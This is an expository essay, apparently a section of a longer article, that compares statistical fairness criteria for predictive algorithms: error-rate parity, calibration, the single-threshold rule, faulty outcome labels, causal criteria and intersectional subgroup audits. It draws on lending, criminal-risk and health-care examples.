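### The single-threshold rule

Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead have a decision-maker estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible, using protected attributes where they improve the estimate, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. They would set the threshold where the expected benefit of a decision equals its expected cost. If society would accept detaining four people to prevent one violent crime, for example, a court should detain defendants whose risk of committing one is at least 25%.

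Corbett-Davies and Goel applied a 25% risk threshold for detention to the COMPAS data from Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. To equalize it with the least overall harm, the court would have to detain some white defendants whose risk was below 25% and release some Black defendants whose risk was above it. White defendants would face too strict a standard. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the harm from the extra releases. Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that equalizing error rates can make both groups worse off.

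Their rule assumes that errors do about the same harm whoever suffers them. They accept that different thresholds may be right when the harm varies between people, when resources are scarce, or when a decision affects others. For example, a lender might set different standards to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run.

In the expanded 2023 version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues illustrate the rule with diabetes screening. They used survey data on about 15,000 American adults to estimate risk by age, body mass index and race. They then applied a recommendation to screen everyone whose risk is at least 1.5%.

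| | Asian Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Have diabetes | 11% | 9% |
| Screened under the rule | 81% | 69% |
| Screened, among people without diabetes | 79% | 67% |

Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian Americans and 1% for White Americans. Some Asian Americans would then miss a worthwhile test, and some White Americans would take one that was not worthwhile.

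This example counts against demographic parity and equal false positive rates, but hardly at all against equality of opportunity, which here compares people who have diabetes. The rule leaves out only people whose risk is below 1.5%, so unscreened people with diabetes make up less than 0.5% of White Americans, while 9% of White Americans have the disease. If the risk estimates are accurate, the rule screens about 95% or more of White Americans with diabetes and, by the same calculation, at least 97% of Asian Americans with it.

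Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every set of group risk distributions, no policy that makes the best decision for each person satisfies demographic parity or has equal false positive rates. Exceptions exist, but a randomly drawn set of distributions has zero probability of being one. The theorem also applies to equality of opportunity, which requires equal false positive rates when the outcome coded as positive is a bad one, such as default. But the theorem concerns exact equality and does not establish how large the gaps are. In the diabetes example, the gap in true positive rates cannot be much more than five percentage points.

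Another theorem covers cases where people disagree about the best decision. Suppose a college can admit a quarter of its applicants. Everyone on the admissions committee wants well-prepared students and more students from a disadvantaged group, but the members weigh these aims differently. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that, for almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that the college could adopt another policy that every member would prefer. In their main proof, the target is whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. An appendix extends the result to the ordinary criterion.

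Every committee member would rather admit a better-prepared applicant than a worse-prepared one from the same group, so an undominated policy must have one threshold per group. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal true positive rates together determine both thresholds. The committee then has nothing left to adjust, so the false positive rates will match only by coincidence.

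Equality of opportunity does not require that last match, so this theorem does not apply to it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that a policy can satisfy a single error-rate condition without being dominated. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against imposing equalized odds, but a much weaker one against imposing equality of opportunity.

### Where the risk levels come from

The single-threshold rule is only as fair as the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a group's base rate determines its members' average risk, but the spread around that average depends on the information the decision-maker uses. In the loan example, the lender gives 750 applicants in Group 2 the same 16% chance of repaying. Suppose rent payment records would split them into 100 people with a 75% chance and 650 with a 7% chance. The lender could then approve the 100 without changing its threshold,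 which would raise Group 2's true positive rate from 60% to 85%. This would mean that part of the apparent difference in risk between the groups came from the lender's lack of information.

A lender can also ignore information on purpose. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to refuse Black applicants and estimates each applicant's risk from ZIP code alone. If Black and white applicants in the same area default at similar rates, the bank's scores are calibrated, and it can apply one threshold to everyone. It still refuses creditworthy Black applicants who live in areas with many defaults. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods. Corbett-Davies and Goel use this case to show that calibration is not enough for fairness. Error rates are worth checking because a low true positive rate for Black applicants would give an auditor reason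 to ask what information the bank had left out.

However, better information does not always close a gap in error rates, and sometimes worse information can close it. In the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel measured how often a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The figure was 76% for Black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from worse predictions. They then merged Black defendants with low and high risks into increasingly large subgroups and gave everyone in a subgroup its average score. The false positive rates became equal when the figure for Black defendants had fallen to 57%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. This weakens the argument of Hardt and colleagues that equal error rates reward institutions for collecting better data, because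 an institution that must equalize only false positive rates could do so by discarding data.

### Hedden's coins

A defender of equal error rates could reply that differences in risk between real groups are themselves suspect, since they often result from past injustice. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, constructs a case with no past injustice. A lottery gives each person a coin, and the coins have different chances of landing heads. A second lottery assigns each person to Room A or Room B. Each coin is labeled with its exact chance of heads. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Hedden assumes for simplicity that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

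| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted heads | 12 people with 75% coins, 9 land heads | 10 people with 60% coins, 6 land heads |
| Predicted tails | 8 people with 12.5% coins, 1 lands heads | 10 people with 40% coins, 4 land heads |
| Base rate | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9/10 = 90% | 6/10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3/10 = 30% | 4/10 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 9/12 = 75% | 6/10 = 60% |

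Ten coins in each room land tails. In Room A, the predictor had predicted heads for three of them, each with a 75% chance of heads, so the false positive rate is 30%. In Room B, it had predicted heads for four, each with a 60% chance of heads, so the rate is 40%. Predictions are less accurate in Room B because its coins' chances of heads are closer to 50%.

No predictor could be expected to do better, and this one does not use information about which room a person is in. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equality of opportunity, equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. A criterion that a perfectly fair predictor violates cannot be necessary for fairness, so one such case is enough for his argument. Because the base rates are equal in this case,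 he also rejects the common view that unequal base rates cause all the problems with these criteria.

Hedden answers the objection that these predictions are fair only because nobody acts on them. He says that even if someone attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, the predictor would still not treat anyone worse because of their room. The argument also works without coins. Suppose a calibrated predictor estimates whether real people will default, and a lottery then divides those people between two rooms. Society may have been unfair in how people came to have good or bad credit, but the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room.

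He acknowledges that rooms have no history of oppression and do not influence how coins land, whereas race and sex affect people's circumstances and behaviour. He also accepts that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. He therefore argues only against the claim that unequal error rates are unfair by definition, and his argument against it is powerful.

The case also depends on each room holding few people. If a lottery divided many thousands of people between the rooms, both would receive nearly the same mix of coins and have nearly equal error rates. When large groups have very different error rates, something other than chance must connect group membership with the outcome, the available information or the decision, and an investigator has good reason to find out which.

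### Replies to the coin case

The philosopher Eleonora Viganò and three co-authors accept Hedden's conclusion for predictions that use data about one individual, but deny that it extends to machine learning, where equal error rates might still be necessary. Hertweck (2023), one of the co-authors, summarizes their argument in *People are not coins*. Someone can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender cannot watch one applicant borrow a thousand times, so it has to learn from how other people behaved. The four also hold that judging people by others' behaviour is sometimes permissible, for instance to prevent a greater harm, but that such judgements must be fair.

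Fleisher answers by changing the case slightly. Suppose a factory makes the coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same chance of heads, and the labels come from past tosses of other coins in the batch. Suppose also that society uses the predictions to hand out a scarce resource that it has decided to distribute by lottery. The predictor now learns from other coins and affects something important, and it still seems fair.

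This defeats the reply as Hertweck states it, but Fleisher's coins keep the feature that made Hedden's case convincing, which is that the label misses nothing because every coin in a batch has the same chance of heads. Borrowers with the same credit history do not all have the same chance of repaying. A better reply is that real predictors miss relevant differences between people, and may miss more of them in one group than in another.

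The philosopher David Gray Grant develops a version of equalized odds that fits this reply. He argues that it is a requirement of procedural fairness, meaning fairness in how an institution reaches its decisions. On his version, whether someone qualifies for a favourable decision depends on what is true of them when the institution decides, not on how events turn out later. In Hedden's rooms, a person would qualify as a "heads person" if their coin favours heads. The predictor identifies exactly these people in both rooms, so it satisfies the revised criterion.

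The revision also changes the verdict on the loan example. Suppose the 100 applicants whom rent records would identify really have a 75% chance of repaying, and the lender's other estimates are exact. If a chance of at least 50% qualifies someone for a loan, then without the rent records the lender approves all 560 qualified applicants in Group 1 but only 250 of the 350 in Group 2, or 71%. With them, it approves every qualified applicant in both groups. The ordinary true positive rates would still differ, at 80% and 85%, but on Grant's version nobody would have a complaint.

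Grant calls what happens to the 100 "evidentiary unfairness", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. Disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who would repay have difficulty showing that they differ from their neighbours.

Grant's version is the most promising way to keep equalized odds as part of the definition of fairness, but an auditor cannot check it directly. The auditor would need to know who had a good chance of repaying when the lender decided, and records show only who repaid. The ordinary error rates are therefore at best indirect evidence of the error rates that matter on this view.

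### Equal care and equal accuracy

Other writers use errors to judge how much an institution cares about the people it affects. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman notes that setting any threshold involves judging how bad each kind of error is. A court has to decide how much worse it is to jail someone harmless than to release someone dangerous, and on her view fairness requires it to weigh these errors in the same way for Black and white defendants. She therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives in each group. According to the encyclopedia, the philosophers Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King similarly argue that fairness requires caring equally about each group, and they treat a difference in this ratio as initial evidence of unfairness.

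The loan example shows how weak this evidence can be. The lender uses a threshold of one half because it weighs the two kinds of error equally for everyone. It makes 80 false positives and 120 false negatives in Group 1, a ratio of 0.67, and 70 false positives and 120 false negatives in Group 2, a ratio of 0.58. Hedden instead uses the ratio of error rates, which is 20% to 20% in Group 1, or 1, and 10% to 40% in Group 2, or 0.25. The groups differ only slightly on the first measure but fourfold on the second, even though the lender weighs errors the same way in both groups.

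Hellman treats a difference in the ratio as only suggestive of unfairness, because the ratio depends on base rates as well as on how an institution weighs errors. The suspicion is strongest when two groups have similar risk levels, because different thresholds are then the most likely explanation. An institution could answer this suspicion by disclosing its threshold and showing that its estimates are accurate.

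Using a single threshold for everyone does not guarantee equal care either. The philosopher Robert Long argues that treating people fairly means giving equal weight to the harm that errors do them. If unnecessarily high bail does more damage to people who are already disadvantaged, a court that cares equally about everyone may need a higher threshold for imposing high bail on them. Corbett-Davies and Goel allow for this possibility, but it makes the single-threshold rule a starting point that depends on how much errors harm different people.

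The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone make a narrower claim than ProPublica's about what unfairness consists in. According to the encyclopedia, they call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. Institutions that use such a model reinforce injustice, especially where past injustice explains why it works badly. Hedden's example of the rooms does not refute this view, because neither room is disadvantaged and nobody can improve on the labels.

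Applying the test requires a suitable measure of accuracy. In the loan example, overall accuracy is almost equal for the two groups and so doesn't reveal a problem, but the scores separate repayers from defaulters less well in Group 2. A randomly chosen repayer has a higher score than a randomly chosen defaulter 82% of the time in Group 1 and 76% of the time in Group 2, counting ties as half. With the rent records, Group 2's figure would rise to 88%, and predictions for Group 1 would stay the same. If Group 2 is disadvantaged and the records are affordable, Lazar and Stone have good grounds to call the lender's model unfair. For violent reoffending in Broward County, the corresponding figures were almost the same for Black and white defendants, so the predictions would not fail the test by this measure, despite the gap in false positive rates.

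### Whether calibration does better

Hedden thinks calibration within groups may be a requirement of fairness. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, he worries that without it the same score would mean different things for different groups. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that calibration cannot prevent this, because everyone belongs to many groups.

Suppose that of the 150 applicants in Group 2 with a 60% score, 75 have permanent jobs, of whom 60 repay, and 75 have casual jobs, of whom 30 repay. In total, 90 repay, so the score is calibrated for Group 2. But applicants with permanent jobs have an 80% chance of repaying, while those with casual jobs have a 40% chance. What the score means for a particular applicant therefore depends on which group the lender has in mind. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Hu objects that defenders of calibration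 assume an answer to it without arguing for it.

A score could mean the same thing for everyone only if it were calibrated in every possible group, and Hu shows that this would require a perfect predictor. For any other predictor, someone could define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. In the loan example, the approved applicants who default are one such group. Each has a score of 90% or 60%, but none of them repays.

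This difficulty doesn't show up in Hedden's coin example because each label gives the coin's own chance of heads, so it is equally reliable whether people are sorted by room, age or occupation before the toss. Calibration looks special in his example partly because he gave the predictor the very information that real predictors lack.

Roth and Tolbert, in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one person's probability from making predictions about many people at once, and argue that statistical tools can efficiently minimize the reference class problem in the second setting. Corbett-Davies and colleagues mention one family of such tools, which calibrates scores for many overlapping subgroups at the same time. A defender of calibration could also say that only some groups matter morally, so fairness doesn't require calibration in every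 imaginable group. That answer is reasonable, but it needs an account of which groups matter and why.

Fleisher adds a case in which failing calibration seems fair. A city wants to remove lead paint from houses, and Black homeowners are more likely to have it. Missing a house could poison a child, while treating a house unnecessarily costs little, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score. The same score then means a higher risk for Black homeowners than for white ones, but nobody has grounds to complain. If this is right, calibration fails as a definition of fairness, just as equal error rates do. Hu's argument is not a defence of equal error rates, because she holds that the reference class problem also affects other group criteria when people use them to draw conclusions about fairness to individuals.

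### From evidence to constraint

Fleisher concludes that all these criteria are best treated as evidence. A gap in error rates is stronger evidence of unfairness the less likely it would be if the system were fair. An investigator should therefore work out in advance what results a fair system would produce, given the moral stakes and what is known about the groups, and compare the actual results with those. If base rates differ and fairness requires calibrated scores, a fair predictor will have unequal error rates, so finding them does not suggest unfairness.

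Whether unequal error rates are unfair also depends on what the decision does to people. Fleisher borrows a case from the philosopher Clinton Castro in which a predictor like COMPAS determines which defendants receive free anger management counselling. Men commit more violent crimes, so men who would not have offended are more likely to receive counselling by mistake than women who would not have. The gap in false positive rates could be the same as in a system that jails people, but few would call the counselling system unfair to men or to women.

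Fleisher judges that the gap in COMPAS's false positive rates is strong evidence of unfairness and outweighs the evidence from calibration. Base rates also differ for other calibrated predictors, but Fleisher reaches a different verdict on COMPAS because unjust social conditions produced the difference in rearrest rates. On this view, the gap is evidence about the whole system to which the tool belongs. Hedden would locate that unfairness in society or in the way courts use the predictions, and would often look for the remedy there. He gives the example of a city that introduces a charge for driving at rush hour and worries about poorer drivers. The city can keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Fleisher thinks it is a mistake to judge a predictor apart from its surroundings. The two disagree about what the word "unfair" should apply to, and more statistics could not settle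 that.

If unequal error rates are evidence of unfairness, constraining a predictor to equalize them may not make it fairer. Raising the risk scores of white defendants until the false positive rates matched would not release any Black defendants. Fleisher calls this "news management" because it changes the evidence of unfairness and leaves the cause in place. A constraint is useful only if satisfying it changes whatever made the gap objectionable. In the loan example, withdrawing approvals from Group 1 would still leave 120 people in Group 2 who would repay without loans, while using the rent records would get loans to 75 of them.

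## Distorted outcomes, hidden causes and subgroups

A predictor can satisfy equality of opportunity and still treat people unfairly. When Hardt and colleagues proposed the criterion, they warned that satisfying it is not conclusive proof of fairness, and they advised its users to choose a reliable target. The criterion compares predictions with recorded outcomes, group by group, so it does not reveal errors in the records, the reasons outcomes differ between groups, or differences within each group.

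### Errors in the recorded outcome

Suppose 400 people in Group 2 would repay their loans in full. The lender records only 300 of them as repayers, because the other 100 would pay late and it counts late payment as default. Group 1's records are accurate. The lender adjusts its predictor to approve 80% of recorded repayers in each group. The predictor also approves 20% of Group 2's late payers.

| Group 2 applicants who would repay in full | Number | Approved |
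|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repayers | 300 | 240 |
| Recorded as defaulters | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | 260 |

An auditor who relies on the records finds a true positive rate of 80% in both groups. The real rate in Group 2 is 260/400, or 65%. More generally, if the records miss a share m of a group's qualified people,

true rate = (1 − m) × measured rate + m × approval rate among the people missed

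The measured rate would be accurate if the lender approved the late payers as often as everyone else who repays. This is unlikely if the lender trained its predictor on the same records, because training then favors predictors that refuse applicants who resemble the late payers.

Better prediction does not solve the problem. A predictor that matched the records perfectly would approve all 300 recorded repayers in Group 2 and none of the 100 late payers. Its measured true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, but its real rate in Group 2 would be 75%. Hardt and colleagues favour their criterion partly because it always permits a perfect predictor, but this is an advantage only if the records are right.

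Faulty records can also create a gap where none exists. Kallus and Zhou (2018) point out in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* that arrest data come disproportionately from heavily patrolled areas. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 released defendants, 400 of whom reoffend. Police rearrest 300 of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and 200 in the lightly policed one. In both groups, a risk tool labels 70% of reoffenders as high risk, whether or not police catch them, and 20% of everyone else, so it satisfies equalized odds.

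In the arrest records, reoffenders who avoid arrest look like people who did not reoffend. The measured false positive rates are therefore

Heavily policed group: (70% × 100 + 20% × 600) ÷ 700 = 27%

Lightly policed group: (70% × 200 + 20% × 600) ÷ 800 = 33%

An auditor would conclude that the tool was harsher on the lightly policed group. A developer who then equalized the measured rates might wrongly label more people in the heavily policed group as high risk.

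### Health costs as a stand-in for health

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found a distorted target in a commercial algorithm that affects millions of American patients. Health systems used it to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's care, which its developers treated as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill White patients, and the algorithm underestimated their needs.

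Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Costs, however, were almost the same for Black and White patients with the same score. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The algorithm was therefore well calibrated for cost, the target its developers had chosen. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average.

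To measure the effect on who got help, the researchers simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a real predictor would have to estimate, so the researchers also trained new predictors on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. These differences are smaller than the simulation's, but they are a better guide to what a hospital could achieve by changing the target alone. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost still almost doubled Black patients'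 share.

The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that the manufacturer used data on more than 3.5 million patients to confirm the bias. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a target that combined predicted cost with predicted health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

The study tested calibration and did not calculate true positive rates, so it does not establish that the algorithm would have passed a test of equality of opportunity, but it does show why such a test could mislead. With cost as the target, equal true positive rates would mean that the algorithm flagged the same share of expensive patients in each group. If it passed over a Black patient whose illness had cost little because it went untreated, the test would not count that as a miss.

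### Outcomes seen only for approved applicants

A real lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, a problem called selective labels. If an auditor in the loan example used only the completed loans, every repayer in the data would be someone the lender had approved. The measured true positive rate would therefore be 100% in both groups, when the real rates are 80% and 60%.

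The same gap in the data affects a lender that uses its past loans to set new thresholds. With the calibrated scores introduced earlier, 432 of Group 1's recorded repayers scored 0.9 and 48 scored 0.6. In Group 2, 90 recorded repayers scored 0.9 and 90 scored 0.6. Suppose the lender decides to be slightly stricter, approving 90% of recorded repayers in each group. In Group 1, it approves only applicants who score 0.9. In Group 2, it approves everyone who scores 0.9 and a random four-fifths of those who score 0.6, which covers 90 + 72 = 162 of the 180 recorded repayers.

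The lender now satisfies equality of opportunity according to its records. But it approves 432 of the 600 people in Group 1 who would repay (72%) and 162 of the 300 in Group 2 (54%). Group 2 does worse because the lender's past decisions left out a larger share of that group's repayers.

Kallus and Zhou call what remains after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". They prove that, under certain conditions, it disadvantages the same group that past decisions disadvantaged. The main condition is that past lenders approved members of one group at lower scores than members of the other. The repayers those lenders approved in the other group then have unusually high scores for their group, so a threshold that 80% of them meet excludes many of the group's other repayers.

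They illustrated this with 100,000 simulated loan applicants, half of them in a disadvantaged group, whose chances of repaying depended on how many bank accounts and late payments they had. Whatever threshold the lender used for the advantaged group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher when derived from past approvals than when derived from all applicants. A lender that adjusted its thresholds using past approvals was therefore always harsher on the disadvantaged group than equality of opportunity allows.

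Kallus and Zhou also propose a correction for cases where the lender has kept the applications it refused. If applicants of a certain kind had a one-in-four chance of approval, the lender counts each approved one as four. This works if past decisions depended only on information in the applications and included some chance. It cannot help the lender in the loan example, because that lender refused everyone below a cut-off and so has no approved applicants to represent them.

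They applied a version of this correction to New York City's stop, question and frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on records of people whom officers had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and imagined that police would use it to decide whom to search. They then adjusted the model so that it targeted the same share of innocent people in every racial group, and estimated what would happen if police applied it to the whole city.

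| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, in the stop records | Innocent people wrongly targeted, estimated for the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |

Adjusting for equalized odds instead left smaller gaps, from 15% for white people to 22% for white Hispanic people. Kallus and Zhou had no data on people whom police did not stop, so they made the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, these people resembled those whom police did stop, even in the features that officers had recorded as grounds for suspicion. Officers chose whom to stop partly because of those features, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

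### Two explanations for the same statistics

Even with perfect records of everyone's outcomes, equality of opportunity and equalized odds cannot show why a score differs between groups. Hardt and colleagues, who proposed both criteria, proved this by constructing two scenarios with identical statistics that most people would judge differently.

In both scenarios, each group makes up half of the applicants. The group variable A is 1 for Group 1 and −1 for Group 2, and the target Y is 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. About 88% of Group 1 and 12% of Group 2 would repay.

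In the profiling scenario, the lender sees a measure of each applicant's financial activity, F, which equals the outcome Y plus standard normal noise. Among people with the same outcome, F does not depend on group. The lender also sees a feature that reveals the applicant's group, A, such as the languages spoken at home. The most accurate score is F + A, so the lender adds points for Group 1 and subtracts them for Group 2.

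In the income scenario, the lender sees each applicant's income, W, on a suitable scale. Group 1 has higher incomes, and the chance of repaying depends only on income. The most accurate score is W, and the lender does not use group membership.

In both scenarios, an applicant from Group 1 with a score of 1 has an 88% chance of repaying, and an applicant from Group 2 with a score of −1 has a 12% chance. In the profiling scenario, both have the same financial activity (F = 0), so the whole difference comes from their groups. In the income scenario, the difference comes from one of them earning more.

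The proof has two steps. The first is to show that a given score implies the same chance of repaying in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, knowing someone's group puts the odds that they repay at e^(2A) to 1. Knowing their financial activity multiplies those odds by e^(2F), so

odds of repaying = e^(2A) × e^(2F) = e^(2(A + F)) = e^(2 × score)

In the income scenario, Hardt and colleagues set the odds of repaying at e^(2W), which equals e^(2 × score). In both scenarios, group membership adds no information about repayment once the score is known.

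The second step is to show that each group has the same distribution of scores in both scenarios. In the profiling scenario, the score is A + Y + noise. Group 1's scores follow a bell curve centred on 2 for the 88% who repay and one centred on 0 for the 12% who default. Group 2's are centred on 0 for the 12% who repay and on −2 for the 88% who default. Hardt and colleagues give incomes exactly these distributions in the income scenario, so each combination of group, score and outcome is as common in one scenario as in the other.

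An oblivious criterion depends only on how common these combinations are, so either both scores satisfy it or neither does. Both violate equalized odds, even the score based only on income. If the criterion instead requires people with the same score to repay at the same rate in every group, both scores satisfy it, even the one based on profiling. Someone who objects to profiling but not to the use of income therefore can't use either criterion to distinguish the two scores.

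In both scenarios, the lender satisfies equalized odds by subtracting A from the score. In the profiling scenario, this leaves F, so the lender stops using group membership. But in the income scenario, it gives W − A, so the lender starts using group membership, and a member of Group 2 can get a loan with a lower income than a member of Group 1 would need. Hardt and colleagues compare this to affirmative action and defend it as a reasonable way to make the lender bear the cost of uncertainty.

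Even with all the lender's features, the auditor could not tell from the data alone which scenario was true, because a dataset with W equal to A + F would be consistent with either. The auditor would also have to know what the features mean and which of them influence the others. Auditors often know some of this, since a column of incomes usually has a label. The proof therefore limits what statistics alone can establish, and an auditor who investigates further can still find out what caused a gap.

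### What causal criteria add

Causal criteria use this further knowledge. A causal model is a diagram of which variables influence which others, and researchers can use it to ask what would have happened if something had been different. In *The long road to fairer algorithms* (2020), Kusner and Loftus describe a test called counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to a different group. The model changes the person's group and whatever group membership influences, such as income, rather than only switching the group recorded in the data.

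A causal model would distinguish the two scenarios, because it shows group affecting the score directly in one and through income in the other. But it cannot establish whether the effect through income is acceptable. If belonging to the other group would have changed an applicant's income, the income score fails counterfactual fairness too. Kusner and Loftus would often consider that result correct. In their example, discrimination by employers makes it harder for disabled people to repay loans. A causal model could estimate who would have repaid without the discrimination.

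That estimate depends on the accuracy of the diagram. Kusner and Loftus explain that many causal models can usually fit the same data, so researchers must also draw on experiments and expert knowledge. Experiments can answer only part of the question, because researchers can change the name on a medical profile to see whether doctors recommend different treatment, but they can't change most of what belonging to an ethnic group involves. Since some influences are unmeasured, Kusner and Loftus also recommend checking how much the conclusions would change if those influences were stronger or weaker.

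### Disparities within groups

A predictor can also pass the test for each protected attribute separately and fail it for combinations of them. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants who would repay in each of four subgroups, and approves these shares of them:

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| White | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Both races | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Separate audits by race and by sex find that the lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay in each group. Yet it refuses three in ten Black women who would repay and only one in ten Black men who would. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give a more extreme example, in which a predictor approves all Black men and white women and nobody else. They call the problem fairness gerrymandering, although it can arise without anyone intending it.

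Stewart (2022) proves in *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* that calibration and equalized odds both allow this kind of disparity. He connects it to a lawsuit that the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used to explain intersectionality, the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups can face discrimination that none of those groups faces as a whole. Five Black women sued General Motors, which had hired no Black women before 1964 and later laid off workers by seniority. The court let them claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not both combined. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964.

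Stewart also proves that a predictor that satisfies equalized odds for every combination of race and sex satisfies it for race and for sex separately. The same is true of equality of opportunity, since a lender that approves 80% of repayers in each of the four subgroups must approve 80% of repayers in any group made by merging them. An auditor who tests the combinations therefore doesn't need to test each attribute separately.

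But as with calibration, the auditor has to stop dividing somewhere, because one possible subgroup is the people the predictor misjudges. Stewart shows that if every possible subgroup were protected, equalized odds would require everyone with the same outcome to have the same score. The predictor would then have to either separate the two outcomes perfectly or give everyone the same score. Even if error rates could differ by up to five percentage points between any two subgroups, the scores of people with the same outcome could differ by at most 0.05.

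Kearns and colleagues propose protecting a large but limited collection of subgroups, such as all those defined by combinations of protected attributes. The number of combinations grows so fast that checking each one soon becomes impractical. They prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is as hard as a well-known learning problem, which here means predicting the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. If a model can predict decisions about repayers better than guessing, the people it picks out form a subgroup that the lender treats differently. No known method solves this problem quickly in every case, but ordinary machine learning often solves it well enough.

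They also used this idea to train predictors. They adapted the training game of Agarwal and colleagues so that the player who sets the penalties looks for the worst-treated subgroup. On data about communities and crime, the method roughly equalized false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 protected attributes, and the predictor was still useful. The researchers published wider tests in 2019. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), these tests showed that common fairness methods often satisfy the criteria for each attribute but leave substantial gaps for combinations of attributes.

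The protection is weakest for small subgroups. Kearns and colleagues multiply each subgroup's gap from the overall rate by its share of the population and limit the product. They chose this measure because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups. For true positive rates, the share is the fraction of the population who belong to the subgroup and would repay. With a limit of 0.01 and 2,000 applicants, a subgroup with 400 repayers could have a gap of at most five percentage points, while one with 40 repayers could have a gap of 50 points.

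### Why true positive rates are noisy in small subgroups

Hardt and colleagues set this difficulty aside in 2016 by assuming that the auditor knows the true rates. The assumption does little harm when there are only a few large groups. If the 2,000 applicants in the loan example are a random sample, the 20-point gap in true positive rates has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 26 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

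Suppose a subgroup of 50 people from Group 2, such as women under 25 with a disability, repay and get approved at the same rates as the rest of Group 2. Their approval rate of 25% is calculated from all 50 people and has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Their true positive rate of 60% is calculated from only the 15 who would repay, so its margin of error is about 25 points, and changing a single decision would move it by almost seven. This makes equality of opportunity harder to check than demographic parity, especially in groups with low base rates, which are often the groups that most concern auditors.

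Comparing many subgroups makes the problem worse. Suppose a lender has 20 subgroups with 15 repayers each, and every repayer has the same 80% chance of approval. The highest and lowest measured approval rates would still differ by about 37 points on average. An auditor who reported only the largest gap would report a serious disparity even though every subgroup had the same chance of approval.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines the "resolution limit" as the point at which the uncertainty exceeds the disparity an auditor is trying to measure. It proposes counting only the part of a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. The gap in the loan example would count as about 14 points instead of 20. If the subgroup of 50 had the same 20-point gap from Group 1, the interval would run from about −5 to 45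 points, so the gap would count as zero.

This measure prevents false alarms, but a count of zero is not evidence that a subgroup is treated fairly. A lender could be refusing qualified members of the small subgroup twice as often as members of Group 1, and the measure would not detect it until the auditor had more data. The subgroups with the least data would therefore have the least protection, as they do under the method of Kearns and colleagues. An auditor who uses either method should report which subgroups were too small to judge.

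### Fairness that does not carry over to new people

Noise also affects training, because a predictor penalized for every gap in the training data may correct for gaps that arose by chance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a training method that gives more weight to gaps with strong statistical support. With many small subgroups, the method balanced accuracy and fairness better than the alternatives tested. When the data contained no well-supported gap, it was as accurate as an unconstrained model.

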